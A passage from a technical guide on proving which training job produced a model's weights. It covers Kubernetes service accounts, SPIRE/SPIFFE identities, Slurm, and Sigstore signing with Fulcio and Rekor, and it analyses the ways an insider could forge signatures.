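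Pod certificates also offer little protection against the tenant. The training code can read the file that holds the private key, and KEP-4317 explicitly excludes hardware-protected keys from its scope. A researcher can copy the key to a laptop and sign with it until the certificate expires. A ten-minute token leaves a shorter window for misuse than a certificate that lasts a day or more. If a company mainly wants to stop its own staff from signing the wrong weights, pod certificates are probably more useful for the trusted fields they give a custom signer than for the protection they give the key.

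The control plane deletes PodCertificateRequests after 15 minutes, so a platform has to copy the request before then to trace a certificate back to its pod.

### One service account per job

So far all runs have shared the account `trainer`. Service accounts are designed to be lightweight, and *Managing Service Accounts* describes users creating them on demand for specific tasks. The platform could create an account called `run-17` for this one job, and the subject in its tokens would be `system:serviceaccount:pretrain:run-17`. Access rules match the subject more often than any other claim, so a service could then distinguish runs without interpreting pod UIDs.

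| | Shared account | One account per job |
|---|---|---|
| What the subject identifies | The team's namespace and a role | One run, if nothing else can use the account |
| What it costs to operate | One account and one set of access rules | A new account for each run, clean-up afterwards, and new rules in outside services |
| Who must not create pods under it | Everyone outside the team | Everyone except the platform, including the researcher who submitted the job |

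The new name does little by itself, because any of the three researchers could still start another pod as `run-17`. Ordinary permissions cannot prevent this while the researchers are allowed to create pods there, so an admission rule has to. The rule must check more than pods, because the Job controller, not the researcher, requests a job's pods. It must also check the template in every Job, JobSet or similar object and reject any that names `run-17`, unless the platform submitted it.

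The simplest arrangement is a launcher, a small platform service that researchers send their job specifications to. The launcher creates the service account before the Job, because the API server rejects pods that name a missing account. Researchers must also lose permission to create tokens for the account, write Secrets in the namespace and open shells in the job's pods. Alternatively, the launcher can give each job its own namespace, where only the platform may create anything. Ordinary permissions are then enough, but the launcher has to set up the job's configuration, volumes and quotas in every namespace.

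The extra accounts add little work inside the cluster, because Kubernetes puts every service account in a group for its namespace and an administrator can grant permissions to the whole group once. Services outside the cluster need more changes. A storage service that admitted "trainer" by its exact subject now needs a rule for each run or one that matches a pattern, and a verifier needs a mapping from accounts to models.

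The launcher should never reuse an account name. If somebody deletes `run-17` and recreates it, tokens from the old and new accounts have the same subject and differ only in the account's UID. A verifier who checks only the subject would confuse the two runs.

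## Getting an identity from SPIRE on Kubernetes and Slurm

Kubernetes determines what its tokens contain, so an administrator who wants an identity that depends on a pod's image, or on the Job that created it, needs other software. A common choice is SPIRE, the reference implementation of the SPIFFE standard. SPIRE issues credentials called SVIDs (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Documents), each of which carries a name called a SPIFFE ID, such as `spiffe://example.org/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer`. The first part of this name, `example.org`, is the trust domain, which covers all the workloads that one organisation's SPIRE servers issue credentials to.

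The administrator writes the rules about which processes get which names. These rules can refer to various properties of a process, but researchers control many of them. With the rules that SPIRE's standard Kubernetes installation creates, an SVID contains no more information about a training job than the subject of a service-account token does.

### From the node to the SVID

A SPIRE server holds the signing keys and the rules, and an agent runs on every node. A training process in `run-17` gets its SVID in five steps:

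1. The agent proves to the server which machine it runs on. This is node attestation, and the agent receives an SVID of its own in return.
2. The server sends the agent the registration entries for its node. Each entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with a list of selectors, the properties that a process must have to get that ID. By default the agent asks for changes every five seconds.
3. The training process connects to the Workload API, a Unix socket that the agent opens on the node and the pod mounts. The process presents no password or token.
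4. The agent learns from the kernel which process is at the other end of the socket, and gathers the selectors of that process. This is workload attestation. On Kubernetes, the agent finds the process's container from records that the kernel keeps, then asks the kubelet about the pod.
5. The agent compares the selectors with the registration entries. An entry matches if the process has every selector on its list, and the agent returns an SVID for each matching entry.

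*Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) explains that the agent must share a host with the processes it serves because the Workload API is unauthenticated by design. A process calls the API without identifying itself, so the pod doesn't need to store an initial secret. However, any process with the right selectors gets the SVID, including a shell that a researcher opens in the container.

Every Kubernetes selector comes from the kubelet's response in step 4, so administrators should leave the plugin's check of the kubelet's certificate on. The `skip_kubelet_verification` setting, documented on pkg.go.dev, turns that check off.

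SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists nine plugins for node attestation. These are the most relevant to a GPU cluster:

| Plugin | What the agent presents | Whom the server has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| `k8s_psat` | A service-account token from its own pod | The cluster's control plane |
| `aws_iid`, `gcp_iit`, `azure_imds` | A signed document or token about the virtual machine | The cloud provider |
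| `tpm_devid` | A certificate for a key in the machine's TPM, a security chip | Whoever set up the chip and issued the certificate |
| `join_token` | A token that the server generated | Whoever carried the token to the machine |

`k8s_psat` is the easiest to run on Kubernetes, but it has the weaknesses of service-account tokens. A researcher who could create pods or tokens under the agent's service account could start a fake agent and collect the SVIDs meant for a node. The agents therefore belong in a namespace that only administrators can use. The cloud documents don't depend on Kubernetes in this way, but they can fail too. NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.14.6*, a copy of SPIRE's release notes, describes a flaw that let one AWS machine impersonate another.

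None of these methods checks what software the node is running. Segat mentions an experimental plugin that lets SPIRE issue identities on a node only while the node passes the integrity checks of Keylime, an open-source tool that uses the TPM. Without a check like this, node attestation is evidence that the job ran on `gpu-012`, but not that the node's operating system was intact.

### Types of SVID and their lifetimes

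An X.509-SVID is a certificate with the SPIFFE ID in its SAN field. The process receives it together with the private key. A JWT-SVID is a token with the SPIFFE ID as its subject, and the process chooses the audience when it asks for one. On the command line, the request looks like this:

```
spire-agent api fetch jwt -audience sigstore
```

A specification digest in the audience would be the tenant's own claim here too, since SPIRE signs whatever audience the process asked for.

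Administrators can also enable an experimental third type, the WIT-SVID (WIT stands for "workload identity token"). It contains its holder's public key, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

SPIRE's defaults have long been one hour for an X.509-SVID and five minutes for a JWT-SVID, and an administrator can change either. The agent replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime, so at the one-hour default a pod goes through about a thousand certificates in 21 days. Some sites want longer lifetimes so that jobs keep working while the SPIRE server is down, and they can set `availability_target` for this purpose. It must be at least 24 hours, and it takes effect only if the certificate lasts at least 12 hours longer, so the certificate must last at least 36 hours. A researcher who copies the private key out of a pod could then use it for up to a day and a half.

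The JWT-SVID is usually the better choice for signing checkpoints because the job needs an identity for a few seconds every two hours and can request a fresh token each time.

### Who sets each selector

Suppose again that one of the three researchers starts their own pod on the ninth day. The selectors in the registration entry determine whether that pod gets the same SVID as the real training pods.

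| Property | Who sets it | Can the researcher's own pod match? |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace | The pod's author, within the permissions that administrators grant | Yes, all three may create pods in "pretrain" |
| Service account | The pod's author, from the accounts in the namespace | Yes |
| Label or annotation | The pod's author, unless admission control overwrites it | Yes |
| Owner, such as the Job `run-17` | The Job controller, or the author of a handmade pod | Yes, by copying the reference |
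| Pod UID | The API server | No |
| Container name and image name | The pod's author | Yes |
| Image digest | It follows from the content of the image, and the kubelet reports it | Only by running the same image |

A label such as `run: run-17` is convenient but proves nothing by itself, because the researcher can put the same label on another pod, including one that is already running. The label becomes useful if a webhook sets it and a validating rule rejects every other attempt to set it.

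A person who creates a pod by hand can forge its owner by filling in the name and UID of an existing Job. The Job controller normally fills in the owner, but Kubernetes stores it in an ordinary metadata field, so the platform needs an admission rule that accepts such references only from the controller. With JobSet, each pod's owner is a child Job but the digest comes from the JobSet above it, so the lookup has to go up one more level.

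SPIRL, a company now called Defakto, sells its own issuer of SPIFFE identities and has published its reasoning on this problem. Its product lets administrators vary the form of the SPIFFE ID and the lifetime of the SVID with conditions on a workload's properties. According to SPIRL's *SVID Issuance Policy*, these conditions may use only six properties: the agent's ID, the names of the cluster, realm and node group, and the pod's namespace and service account. SPIRL gives two reasons for leaving out the rest:

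- Anyone who may create a pod can pick its name, node, container name and image name, so a condition on them restricts nothing beyond the permission to create pods.
- Labels, annotations and image digests describe the content of the workload, and SPIRL wants its conditions to depend only on identity that the platform sets.

The first reason is a good test for any registration entry, but within a namespace the service account fails it too. SPIRL's list can be used to distinguish the "pretrain" namespace from another team's, but not to tell apart two pods that the three researchers start in "pretrain".

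The second reason fits access control better than provenance. An administrator who grants database access has good cause to ignore a program's content, which changes with every release, but a verifier of a model cares mostly about content. SPIRL's *Kubernetes Workload Attestor* does list some of the excluded values, namely pod UIDs, owners and labels, among those that an administrator can put into a SPIFFE ID. Including them there doesn't grant the workload anything, but it lets a verifier read them.

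HPE's Swarm Learning, an older use of SPIRE in model training, shows how easily a registration entry can come to depend on a value the tenant chooses. Several organisations use it to train a shared model, each on its own hosts. HPE recommends one SPIRE agent per host, each with its own join token, and one registration entry for each component. According to the documentation, if the entry refers to an environment variable or a label, the operator must put the same value into the `docker run` command that starts the component. Anyone who knows the value and can run Docker on that host can then start a different program with the same identity. That may be acceptable where each organisation controls its own hosts and mainly wants to know which organisation is calling, but it would not help a company that is worried about its own researchers.

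### What an image digest adds

A registration entry can require the process to run in a container with a particular image digest. The researcher still chooses the image, but cannot build a different one with the same digest without breaking SHA-256. SPIRL's *Docker Workload Attestor* describes a digest that stays the same when somebody copies the image to another registry or gives it a new tag, since neither changes the content.

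The condition must apply to the container requesting the identity. A pod can hold several containers, and an entry that only requires the approved image somewhere in the pod would also match processes in the pod's other containers. These can include debug containers, which Kubernetes lets people with the right permission add to a running pod. A debug container shares the pod's UID, owner, labels and service account with the training program, so only its own image distinguishes it.

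With the digest in the registration entry, a pod with altered code in a new image gets no SVID. The researcher can get around this by using the approved image and changing only the command:

```yaml
image: registry.example/train@sha256:a41c...
command: ["python", "/ckpt/swap.py"]
```

The script `swap.py` is on the checkpoint volume, outside the image. It could replace a checkpoint, request an SVID and sign the new file. **An image digest fixes the image's contents, but what the container does with them depends on its arguments, environment and mounted files.** A general-purpose image with Python and a shell can run nearly anything, so a verifier can learn very little about the job from its digest. An image that contains a single training program with fixed settings would be harder to misuse, but the pod's author can still replace its command.

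The same gap exists for configuration. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* discusses AI agents on Kubernetes that publish an "agent card", a file that other programs read to find and use the agent. An attacker who can edit the ConfigMap that contains the card can redirect traffic, and the workload's identity will still be valid because the pod hasn't changed.

### Checking who signed the image

Every build changes the image digest, and updating the registration entries each time is tedious. SPIRE's Kubernetes and Docker plugins can instead check whether an approved party signed the image with Sigstore. According to NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.15.0*, this feature is no longer experimental as of that version.

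In SPIRL's version of the check, when a process asks for an SVID, the agent fetches the signatures for its image and compares the signer with a list of permitted identities, such as one release workflow in one GitHub repository. It also checks Rekor, Sigstore's public log, to confirm that the signature was made while the signing certificate was valid. By default, it also requires a signed SLSA provenance statement for the image. If these checks pass, the agent adds the signer and the signer's OIDC issuer to the properties of the process, where the rules can refer to them.

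If the check fails, workload attestation still succeeds and the agent leaves those properties out. SPIRL designed it this way so that a Rekor outage doesn't stop every workload from getting credentials. On a training cluster, the rules must therefore require the signer's identity. If a rule specifies only the namespace and service account, unsigned images will still receive SVIDs, with only a warning in the agent's log. The agent also cannot check images that the pod pulls with its own registry password. It caches a successful check for five minutes, so it may keep accepting a signer for that long after the administrator removes them.

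By contrast, in *sigstore attestation* from Teleport, another vendor, the program on the node only collects the signatures. The central server evaluates them against its policies when it handles the request for an SVID. That seems preferable for a provenance system, because the decision doesn't depend on the machine that runs the tenant's code.

A signature check accepts every image the release workflow has ever signed, including last year's version with a known bug, unless the rules set a cutoff date. That is often fine for access control, but a provenance record should still include the digest so that the verifier can tell which image ran. Neither the signature nor the digest covers the command or the configuration.

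### Registration entries and ClusterSPIFFEID

An administrator can create an entry by hand. Adapted from an example in KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE*, the command for one node of the example run would be:

```
spire-server entry create \
  -spiffeID spiffe://example.org/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer \
  -parentID spiffe://example.org/spire/agent/k8s_psat/gpu-cluster/e615... \
  -selector k8s:ns:pretrain \
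  -selector k8s:sa:trainer
```

The parent ID names the agent that may hand out this identity, and here it contains the node's UID. Covering 64 nodes would take 64 such entries, or one entry for a group of nodes.

On Kubernetes, the SPIRE Controller Manager usually does this work. It watches the pods in the cluster and creates an entry for each one, following a template in an object called a ClusterSPIFFEID. The entry selects the pod by its UID, which nobody can choose, so the SVID does go to the pod that the controller had in mind. What the SVID says about that pod depends on the template. SPIFFE's *Identifiers* gives the default that comes with SPIRE's Helm chart, the standard installation package:

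```
spiffe://{{ .TrustDomain }}/ns/{{ .PodMeta.Namespace }}/sa/{{ .PodSpec.ServiceAccountName }}
```

SPIRE's default ID template applies to all pods, and SPIFFE considers it sufficient for many uses. All 64 training pods and the extra pod from the ninth day get the same ID, `spiffe://example.org/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer`. A company that installs SPIRE and keeps the default gets shorter-lived credentials and a standard format, but its verifiers still can't distinguish those pods.

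A more specific template for the training namespace might look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: spire.spiffe.io/v1alpha1
kind: ClusterSPIFFEID
metadata:
  name: pretrain-pods
spec:
  spiffeIDTemplate: "spiffe://{{ .TrustDomain }}/ns/{{ .PodMeta.Namespace }}/pod/{{ .PodMeta.UID }}"
  namespaceSelector:
    matchLabels:
      kubernetes.io/metadata.name: pretrain
  workloadSelectorTemplates:
  - "k8s:container-image:registry.example/train@sha256:a41c..."
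```

Each pod now has a different SPIFFE ID, and only a process in a container with the approved image can obtain it. A verifier who sees the ID can look up the pod by its UID if the platform has kept a record of the pod. SPIRE checks the image digest when it issues the SVID but doesn't include it in the ID, so a verifier who wants to rely on the digest needs evidence of which template was in force at the time.

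It is tempting to put the Job's UID into the path as well. The Job controller writes it into a label on every pod, and the template can read labels. But the author of a handmade pod can write the same label, despite its official-looking prefix, and would then get a SPIFFE ID with the real Job's UID in it. The template has to take the value from a field that tenants can't set, or admission control has to protect the label. (Tekton avoids templates by registering each run separately, and server plugins can add further claims to an SVID.)

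The default ClusterSPIFFEID still applies unless the administrator excludes the namespace from it, and if it applies, each training pod receives two SVIDs. SPIFFE warns that some workloads only handle one reliably, and the program might sign with the less specific SVID.

### Slurm

Many research clusters run Slurm, a job scheduler from supercomputing, instead of Kubernetes. A researcher submits a shell script with the command `sbatch`, a central controller assigns it to nodes, and a daemon on each node starts the script as ordinary Linux processes, often without containers. Slurm has no service accounts or pods by which to identify a job.

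SPIRE's Unix plugin can identify such a process by its user and group. It can also find the program's path, and CNCFStack's *Agent plugin*, a copy of the plugin's documentation, describes an option to hash the program file. But a training job's program file is normally the Python interpreter, which has the same hash whatever script it runs, and the user ID is the same for every job a researcher submits.

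SPIFFE's reference now also lists a workload attestor for Slurm, which "allows selectors based on Slurm job information", but the reference does not name the selectors. Neither the release notes for 1.15.0 nor NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.15.1* mentions the plugin, so it was probably added in a later version.

To be of any use, the plugin must get from a process to a job in a way that the process can't influence. The environment variable `SLURM_JOB_ID` would be a poor source, because a program can start another program with any environment it likes. The kernel's control groups are a better one. Slurm can place all the processes of a job in a control group whose path contains the job's ID, and an ordinary user can't move a process into somebody else's group. The Kubernetes plugin finds containers in much the same way, so this is the likely method here too. Once the agent has the job's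 ID, it could get the rest from Slurm's records:

| Job field | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Job ID | Slurm's controller |
| User | Slurm, which authenticates whoever submits the job |
| Account (the group that Slurm charges for the job) and partition (a set of nodes) | The researcher, from those the administrators permit |
| Job name and comment | The researcher, freely |

An entry that matches on the job's name would be as weak as one that matches on a pod label. Slurm's documentation describes a similar problem with the SELinux context, a security label for the job's processes. The submission command fills it in automatically, but users can override it, so sites must validate it with a `job_submit` plugin in the controller. That plugin serves the same purpose as admission control in Kubernetes, and it would also be the natural place to check or hash the submitted script.

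A job ID identifies one run but not all the code that runs in it. The researcher can use `srun` to start a second program in the same job, and that program has the same job ID and user. Slurm scripts also tend to call code in the researcher's home directory, so the platform would have to pin that code separately, as it would for code on a shared filesystem in Kubernetes.

Some sites combine the two systems. Slurm's developer, SchedMD, offers slurm-bridge, which lets Slurm schedule workloads on a Kubernetes cluster. In an example from SchedMD's *User Management in Slurm-bridge*, an admission policy writes the Slurm account, the user and a job name into annotations on the Kubernetes object. The processes run in pods, so SPIRE's Kubernetes plugin applies and the annotations stay attached to the job. The policy fills in the job name only if the researcher hasn't already set one, so that annotation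 isn't reliable. The user's name would be trustworthy only if the policy always overwrites any value the researcher set.

### Obtaining an SVID on a job's behalf

In the setups described so far, the training process requests the SVID, so the researcher's code holds it. SPIRE has two interfaces that let a platform component request it instead.

The older one is the Delegated Identity API. An administrator adds the component's SPIFFE ID to a list of authorised delegates, and the component can then request SVIDs for other workloads on the same node. It can send the agent a process ID, and the agent attests that process as usual. It can also send a set of selectors of its own choosing, and the agent returns any matching SVIDs without further checks. SPIFFE states that a delegate can impersonate any workload for which it can obtain SVIDs. An attacker who exploits a bug in a delegate on `gpu-012`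 could get every identity that the agent on that node may issue.

The Broker API is newer and still experimental. A broker, again a component on the administrator's list, sends the agent a reference to a workload and never supplies selectors. The agent looks up the referenced workload and works out its selectors. The reference can be a process ID or a Kubernetes object, and the object need not be a pod. The SPIFFE specification of this API gives examples with a Deployment, a service account and a custom resource. A reference to the example run would contain:

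```
type: { plural: "jobs", group: "batch" }
key:  { namespace: "pretrain", name: "run-17" }
uid:  "4d7a..."
```

If the reference contains both a name and a UID, the agent must check that they belong to the same object and refuse otherwise. If somebody deletes the Job `run-17` and creates another with the same name, the new Job therefore doesn't match the old reference.

This suits training jobs for two reasons. First, the platform computes the specification digest from the Job, so an SVID for the Job identifies the same object as the digest. Second, the private key or token goes to the broker, so the researcher's code never has it and a shell in a pod gives no access to it.

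The broker authenticates to the agent with its own X.509-SVID and may use only the reference types on its list. By default, the agent accepts references only over a local socket, and an administrator must allow each type separately before a broker can use it over the network. Kubernetes references have no default mode, so the administrator must also choose between "enforced", where the agent checks with Kubernetes that the broker has permission for the referenced object, and "permissive", which skips this check. A signing service for "pretrain" should run in enforced mode with permission only for Jobs in that namespace, because in permissive mode it could request the identity of any object that its reference types cover.

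The specification leaves the form of the SPIFFE ID to each implementation. For objects other than pods, SPIRE derives generic selectors such as the object's kind and name, and the researcher chose the name `run-17`. The platform still has to put the UID or the specification digest into the identity, or into a statement that the broker signs. The broker must also stop using an SVID once the object no longer exists. A cluster that automatically deletes finished Jobs should keep each one until the broker has signed that Job's last checkpoint.

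## Turning the identity into a signature with Sigstore

A service-account token or an SVID expires within minutes or hours, but people may use a model for years after its training. Sigstore's keyless signing lets the job use its short-lived token to produce a signature that people can still verify after the token expires. The job exchanges the token for a certificate that lasts ten minutes, signs the model with a key it uses once, and has a trusted service record the time. The method is called keyless because nobody has to store or protect the key afterwards.

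The certificate includes only part of the token's contents. For a Kubernetes token, it includes the namespace, the service account and the address of the cluster's OIDC issuer.

### From the token to a signed checkpoint

Suppose worker 0 of `run-17` has just written a checkpoint. The worker then communicates with Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and with the log Rekor. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes Fulcio's part, steps 3 to 5 below.

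1. The signing program hashes the checkpoint files and writes the statement it will sign.
2. It generates a new key pair.
3. It reads the token with the audience "sigstore" and signs the token's subject, `system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer`, with the new private key. It sends Fulcio the token, the public key and this signature. (A standard certificate signing request can replace the key and signature.)
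4. Fulcio takes the issuer's address from the token, downloads the issuer's public keys from there and checks the token. It then checks the signature on the subject against the submitted public key.
5. Fulcio fills in a certificate and submits a preliminary version to a certificate transparency (CT) log, an append-only list of all the certificates it issues. The log returns a signed promise to include the entry. Fulcio adds the promise to the certificate, signs it and sends it to the job.
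6. The program signs the statement with the private key and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor.
7. The program deletes the private key and saves everything a verifier needs in one file, called a bundle, next to the checkpoint.

The hashing should come first because the token and, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate both expire after ten minutes. At one gigabyte per second per machine, a 2-terabyte checkpoint takes about 33 minutes to hash on one machine, or half a minute across all 64.

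The signature on the subject is evidence that the requester holds the private key, but not that the requester is the training pod. A researcher who copies the token to a laptop can generate a key there and get an equivalent certificate. Sigstore's procedure doesn't mark tokens as used, so the researcher could probably exchange the same one several times. An exchange in the token's last minute gives a certificate valid for another ten minutes, so a stolen ten-minute token allows almost twenty minutes of signing.

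### Why the signature outlasts the certificate

A Sigstore verifier checks whether the certificate was valid when the signer used it, unlike a web browser, which rejects an expired certificate. The verifier therefore needs a time from a source other than the signer. In the most widely used version of Rekor, the log signs the time it accepted the entry. A timestamp authority, a service that signs a digest together with the current time, can provide the time instead.

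If worker 0's certificate is valid from 00:02 to 00:12 on 1 October 2026 and the log accepted the signature at 00:03, a verifier in 2029 can still confirm that the signature fell within those ten minutes. The bundle contains the certificate, the signed time and a proof that the entry is in the log, so the verifier doesn't have to contact the cluster, which may no longer exist. If somebody recovers the private key from a memory dump in 2027 and signs another file with it, verification will fail because the recorded time will be after the certificate expired.

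This protection depends on the verifier checking the time. It also covers only the signature's date, because a researcher can sign a months-old file today.

### Rekor v1 and v2

In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that is cheaper to run. Early in 2026, Sigstore (2026) still expected v2 to become the default within months, but the project now plans to keep v1 as the public default "for the foreseeable future". Switching to v2 would break older clients, as will the coming switch to quantum-resistant signature algorithms, so the project wants to delay the disruption until it is unavoidable. Anyone can opt in to v2 in production.

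| | Rekor v1 (default) | Rekor v2 (opt-in) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted time | The log signs it | The client must get it from a timestamp authority |
| What the client sends | The whole signed statement | With current clients, only a hash of it |
| Address of the log | One permanent address | A new address each year, after which Sigstore freezes the old log |
| Looking for your own entries | No search by certificate identity | No search, but a monitor can read entries in bulk |

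A v2 signature without a separate timestamp is useless once the certificate expires. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool, AICR, that blocks signing to v2 unless it has a timestamp authority. Because the log's address changes, the signing program for a long job should fetch Sigstore's current configuration each time it signs. If a run starts in December and reads the address only once, the log at that address may no longer accept entries in January.

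An entry in the log is no evidence that a signature is legitimate. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that an attacker with a compromised identity can sign something and have the log record it like any other entry. The log only helps if the identity's owner monitors it. In the example, the researcher's extra pod on the ninth day would add an entry under "trainer" that matches none of the 252 real checkpoints, and a monitor with a list of those checkpoints could raise an alarm.

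Monitoring is the main reason NVIDIA opted into v2. When NVIDIA scanned the public v1 log for its own release identity, the scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Scans are roughly a hundred times faster with v2, so one worker can keep up.

### What Fulcio keeps from each token

Fulcio handles each token according to the type its administrator has configured for the token's issuer. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* lists the claims each type needs and the SAN that Fulcio builds from them.

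| Token from | SAN in the certificate | Other token data in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A person's login | The email address | Issuer |
| Kubernetes | A URI with the namespace and service account | Issuer |
| SPIFFE | The SPIFFE ID, unchanged | Issuer |
| A configured build service | A URI built from a template | Issuer and up to 15 further fields |

According to the documentation, a Kubernetes token must include the pod's name and UID. But the code in Sigstore's *principal.go* (2022) reads these values and never uses them. It also doesn't check that they are present, so a token requested on a laptop without naming a pod should produce the same certificate. The certificate also omits the service account's UID, so it doesn't distinguish `run-17` from a later account with the same name.

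The certificate does not include the pod's UID, which is the only value in a Kubernetes token that identifies a particular specification. To trace a signature back to its pod, the platform has to record the link between them somewhere else.

For a SPIFFE token, Fulcio checks that the trust domain in the SPIFFE ID exactly matches the one in its configuration, then copies the whole ID into the certificate. The certificate therefore includes whatever the administrator's SPIRE template puts into the ID, such as the pod's UID.

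Build services such as GitHub Actions and GitLab use the type `ci-provider`. Their administrators write templates that combine token claims into a SAN and certificate extensions, which are additional fields identified by fixed numbers. Sigstore defines several extensions, including ones for the source repository, the build instructions, the event that started the build and the address of the individual run. Some extensions hold digests. Adding such a provider used to require new code in Fulcio, but since September 2024 a configuration file has been enough.

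These templates can also contain default values. If a token has a claim with the same name as a default, the claim overrides the default. An administrator who uses a default as a fixed value, such as the name of the data centre, should check that tenants can't get a claim with the same name as the default into their tokens.

### The certificate for a training pod

The following certificate is what a Fulcio instance that accepts the example cluster would issue to worker 0, with some standard fields left out:

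```
Serial Number: 5b:1e:...
Issuer: O=example.org, CN=fulcio
Validity
    Not Before: Oct  1 00:02:00 2026 GMT
    Not After : Oct  1 00:12:00 2026 GMT
Subject Public Key Info: EC, P-256, 04:9d:...
X509v3 Subject Alternative Name: critical
    URI:https://kubernetes.io/namespaces/pretrain/serviceaccounts/trainer
1.3.6.1.4.1.57264.1.1: https://oidc.cluster.example
1.3.6.1.4.1.57264.1.8: https://oidc.cluster.example
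CT Precertificate SCTs: ...
```

Both numbered fields hold the OIDC issuer. Sigstore changed how the issuer is encoded and kept the older field for clients that still use it. The "Issuer" near the top is Fulcio.

| Field | Who wrote it | Could the researcher have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Fulcio | Only by choosing when to make the request |
| Public key | The signing program in the pod | Yes |
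| SAN | Fulcio, from the namespace and service account in the token | Yes, among the accounts they can use |
| OIDC issuer | Fulcio, from the address that the API server put into the token | No |
| CT log's promise (SCT) | The CT log | No |

The pod the researcher starts on the ninth day gets the same SAN and OIDC issuer. Its certificate differs only in the serial number, key, times and log promise, and a verifier can't know what values to expect for those.

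The SAN also doesn't identify the cluster. Every Kubernetes certificate from Fulcio has a SAN that begins with `https://kubernetes.io/`, whoever owns the cluster. Anyone can rent a cluster from a cloud provider, create the namespace "pretrain" and the account "trainer", and get this SAN from the public Fulcio. A verifier must therefore check the OIDC issuer as well as the SAN.

### Choosing the name

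Sigstore recommends that the SAN be the value that someone writing a verification rule would naturally type after `--certificate-identity` in the verification command. It should be as specific as possible without changing from run to run, and no other resource under the same issuer should be able to obtain it. The provider should also document its format.

The advice is to avoid random identifiers that change with each instance. Nobody can know such a value in advance, so people write a pattern instead, which usually matches far more than they intended. For example, GitHub gives each run of a job a unique number, but Sigstore decided against using it as the SAN because most users would accept every job in the repository.

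Each of the names that a training job might use has a drawback by this standard:

| Name in the SAN | Stable between runs? | Likely rule | What else the rule accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account `trainer` | Yes | The exact name | Any pod a researcher starts under the account |
| A SPIFFE ID with the pod's UID | No, and it differs between the pods of one run | A pattern for the whole namespace | Any pod in the namespace that can get an SVID |
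| Account `run-17` | No, but all pods of the run share it | The exact name, for this model only | Nothing, if admission control reserves the account |

A company that trains four large models a year can easily keep a list of four account names. A company with thousands of small fine-tuning runs would soon replace the list with the wildcard `run-*`.

The warning applies to the SAN because verification rules normally match on it. A run identifier is still useful in an extension or in the signed statement, where an investigator can use it to find the run and a verifier who only cares about the team can ignore it.

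### What the signature covers

Fulcio certifies a public key and never receives the model. The program that holds the private key controls what gets signed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes integrity claims, which are about a model's digest, from provenance claims, which are about how the model was produced.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, covers integrity. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes its manifest, a list of file hashes under a single signature, as in Red Hat's Granite example. Because one signature covers the whole list, verification fails if somebody combines the weights of one checkpoint with the configuration of another. If each file were signed separately, every signature in that mix would still be valid. The manifest also lets many machines hash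 files at the same time and lets users check only the files they need. The signer can hash sections of very large files separately, and can combine all these hashes into a root hash, a single digest for the whole model.

The manifest is an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open format that pairs the digests of artifacts with a typed description of them, called a predicate. A DSSE envelope holds the statement and its signature, and the Sigstore bundle adds the certificate and the log's proof.

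Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the standard tool for this format, can sign automatically with identities from GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite. The list doesn't include Kubernetes or SPIFFE, so a job on the company's own cluster has to pass its token to the tool explicitly. Published models are often signed with a person's or team's identity. For example, IBM tells users who verify a Granite model to expect the address `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`, which identifies the publisher and not a training job.

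A provenance statement can use the same in-toto format and the same envelope, with SLSA's fields as the predicate:

| | OMS manifest | Provenance statement |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | Every file with its hash | Who ran what, with which parameters and inputs |
| What a user can detect | Changed, missing or mixed files | A model from an unexpected process |
| What the signer needs to know | The files | The job as the platform ran it |

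The platform's provenance statement and the training pod's manifest complement each other. In the GitHub discussion *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean suggests that every statement about a model should refer to it by its root hash. It would then be clear that the provenance statement and the manifest concern the same model, even if they were signed weeks apart.

If the researcher's code writes the provenance statement and signs it as "trainer", every field in it is the tenant's own claim, including `builder.id` and any specification digest.

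The Coalition recommends signing as soon as possible after the files exist, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication. It also considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

### Public or private Sigstore

The Sigstore project runs free public instances of Fulcio and Rekor, and a company can also run its own. The choice affects what outsiders learn about the training, which clusters can take part, and how strong the log is as evidence.

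Signing all 252 checkpoints through the public instance would add 252 permanent entries to Rekor and 252 certificates to the CT log. Each certificate contains the namespace, the service account and the cluster's issuer address. A competitor could see when the run began, how long it lasted and when it stalled. A service account named after an unannounced model would reveal the model's name. Sigstore (2026) also offers a copy of Rekor in BigQuery, Google's database service, where anyone can search it easily.

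The public Fulcio also has to accept the issuer. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* lists Kubernetes clusters on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and a single registry's trust domain for SPIFFE. A company with its own data centre or SPIRE server would have to get the Sigstore project to add its issuer. The issuer's keys must also be reachable from the internet, because Fulcio downloads them to check each token. A private Fulcio can accept any issuer the company configures, including one that is reachable only on the internal network.

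A private instance is more work. The company has to run Fulcio, a CT log and Rekor, plus a timestamp authority if it chooses Rekor v2. It must also distribute their keys and certificates to every client in a file called `trusted_root.json`, according to Petrov (2026), who set up such an instance. A second file, `signing_config.json`, configures the services used for signing. The model-signing tool uses one file that combines both. The newer version in securesign's *Model Transparency* can fetch the settings and later key changes automatically after a one-time setup. Outside users also need the company's root keys, from a source they trust, before they can verify anything.

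The more serious drawback is that outsiders have to trust the company's administrators. If the same people run Fulcio, the log and the clock, they can issue a certificate for any name and backdate the signature. A private log still guards against a researcher who has no access to it, but it is weak evidence that the company itself has been honest. An outside timestamp authority would at least prevent backdating, and the company would disclose little because it sends only a digest. Sigstore also designed Rekor v2 to work with witnesses, independent parties who countersign the state of a log so that its operator can't rewrite it undetected.

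| | Public instance | Private instance |
|---|---|---|
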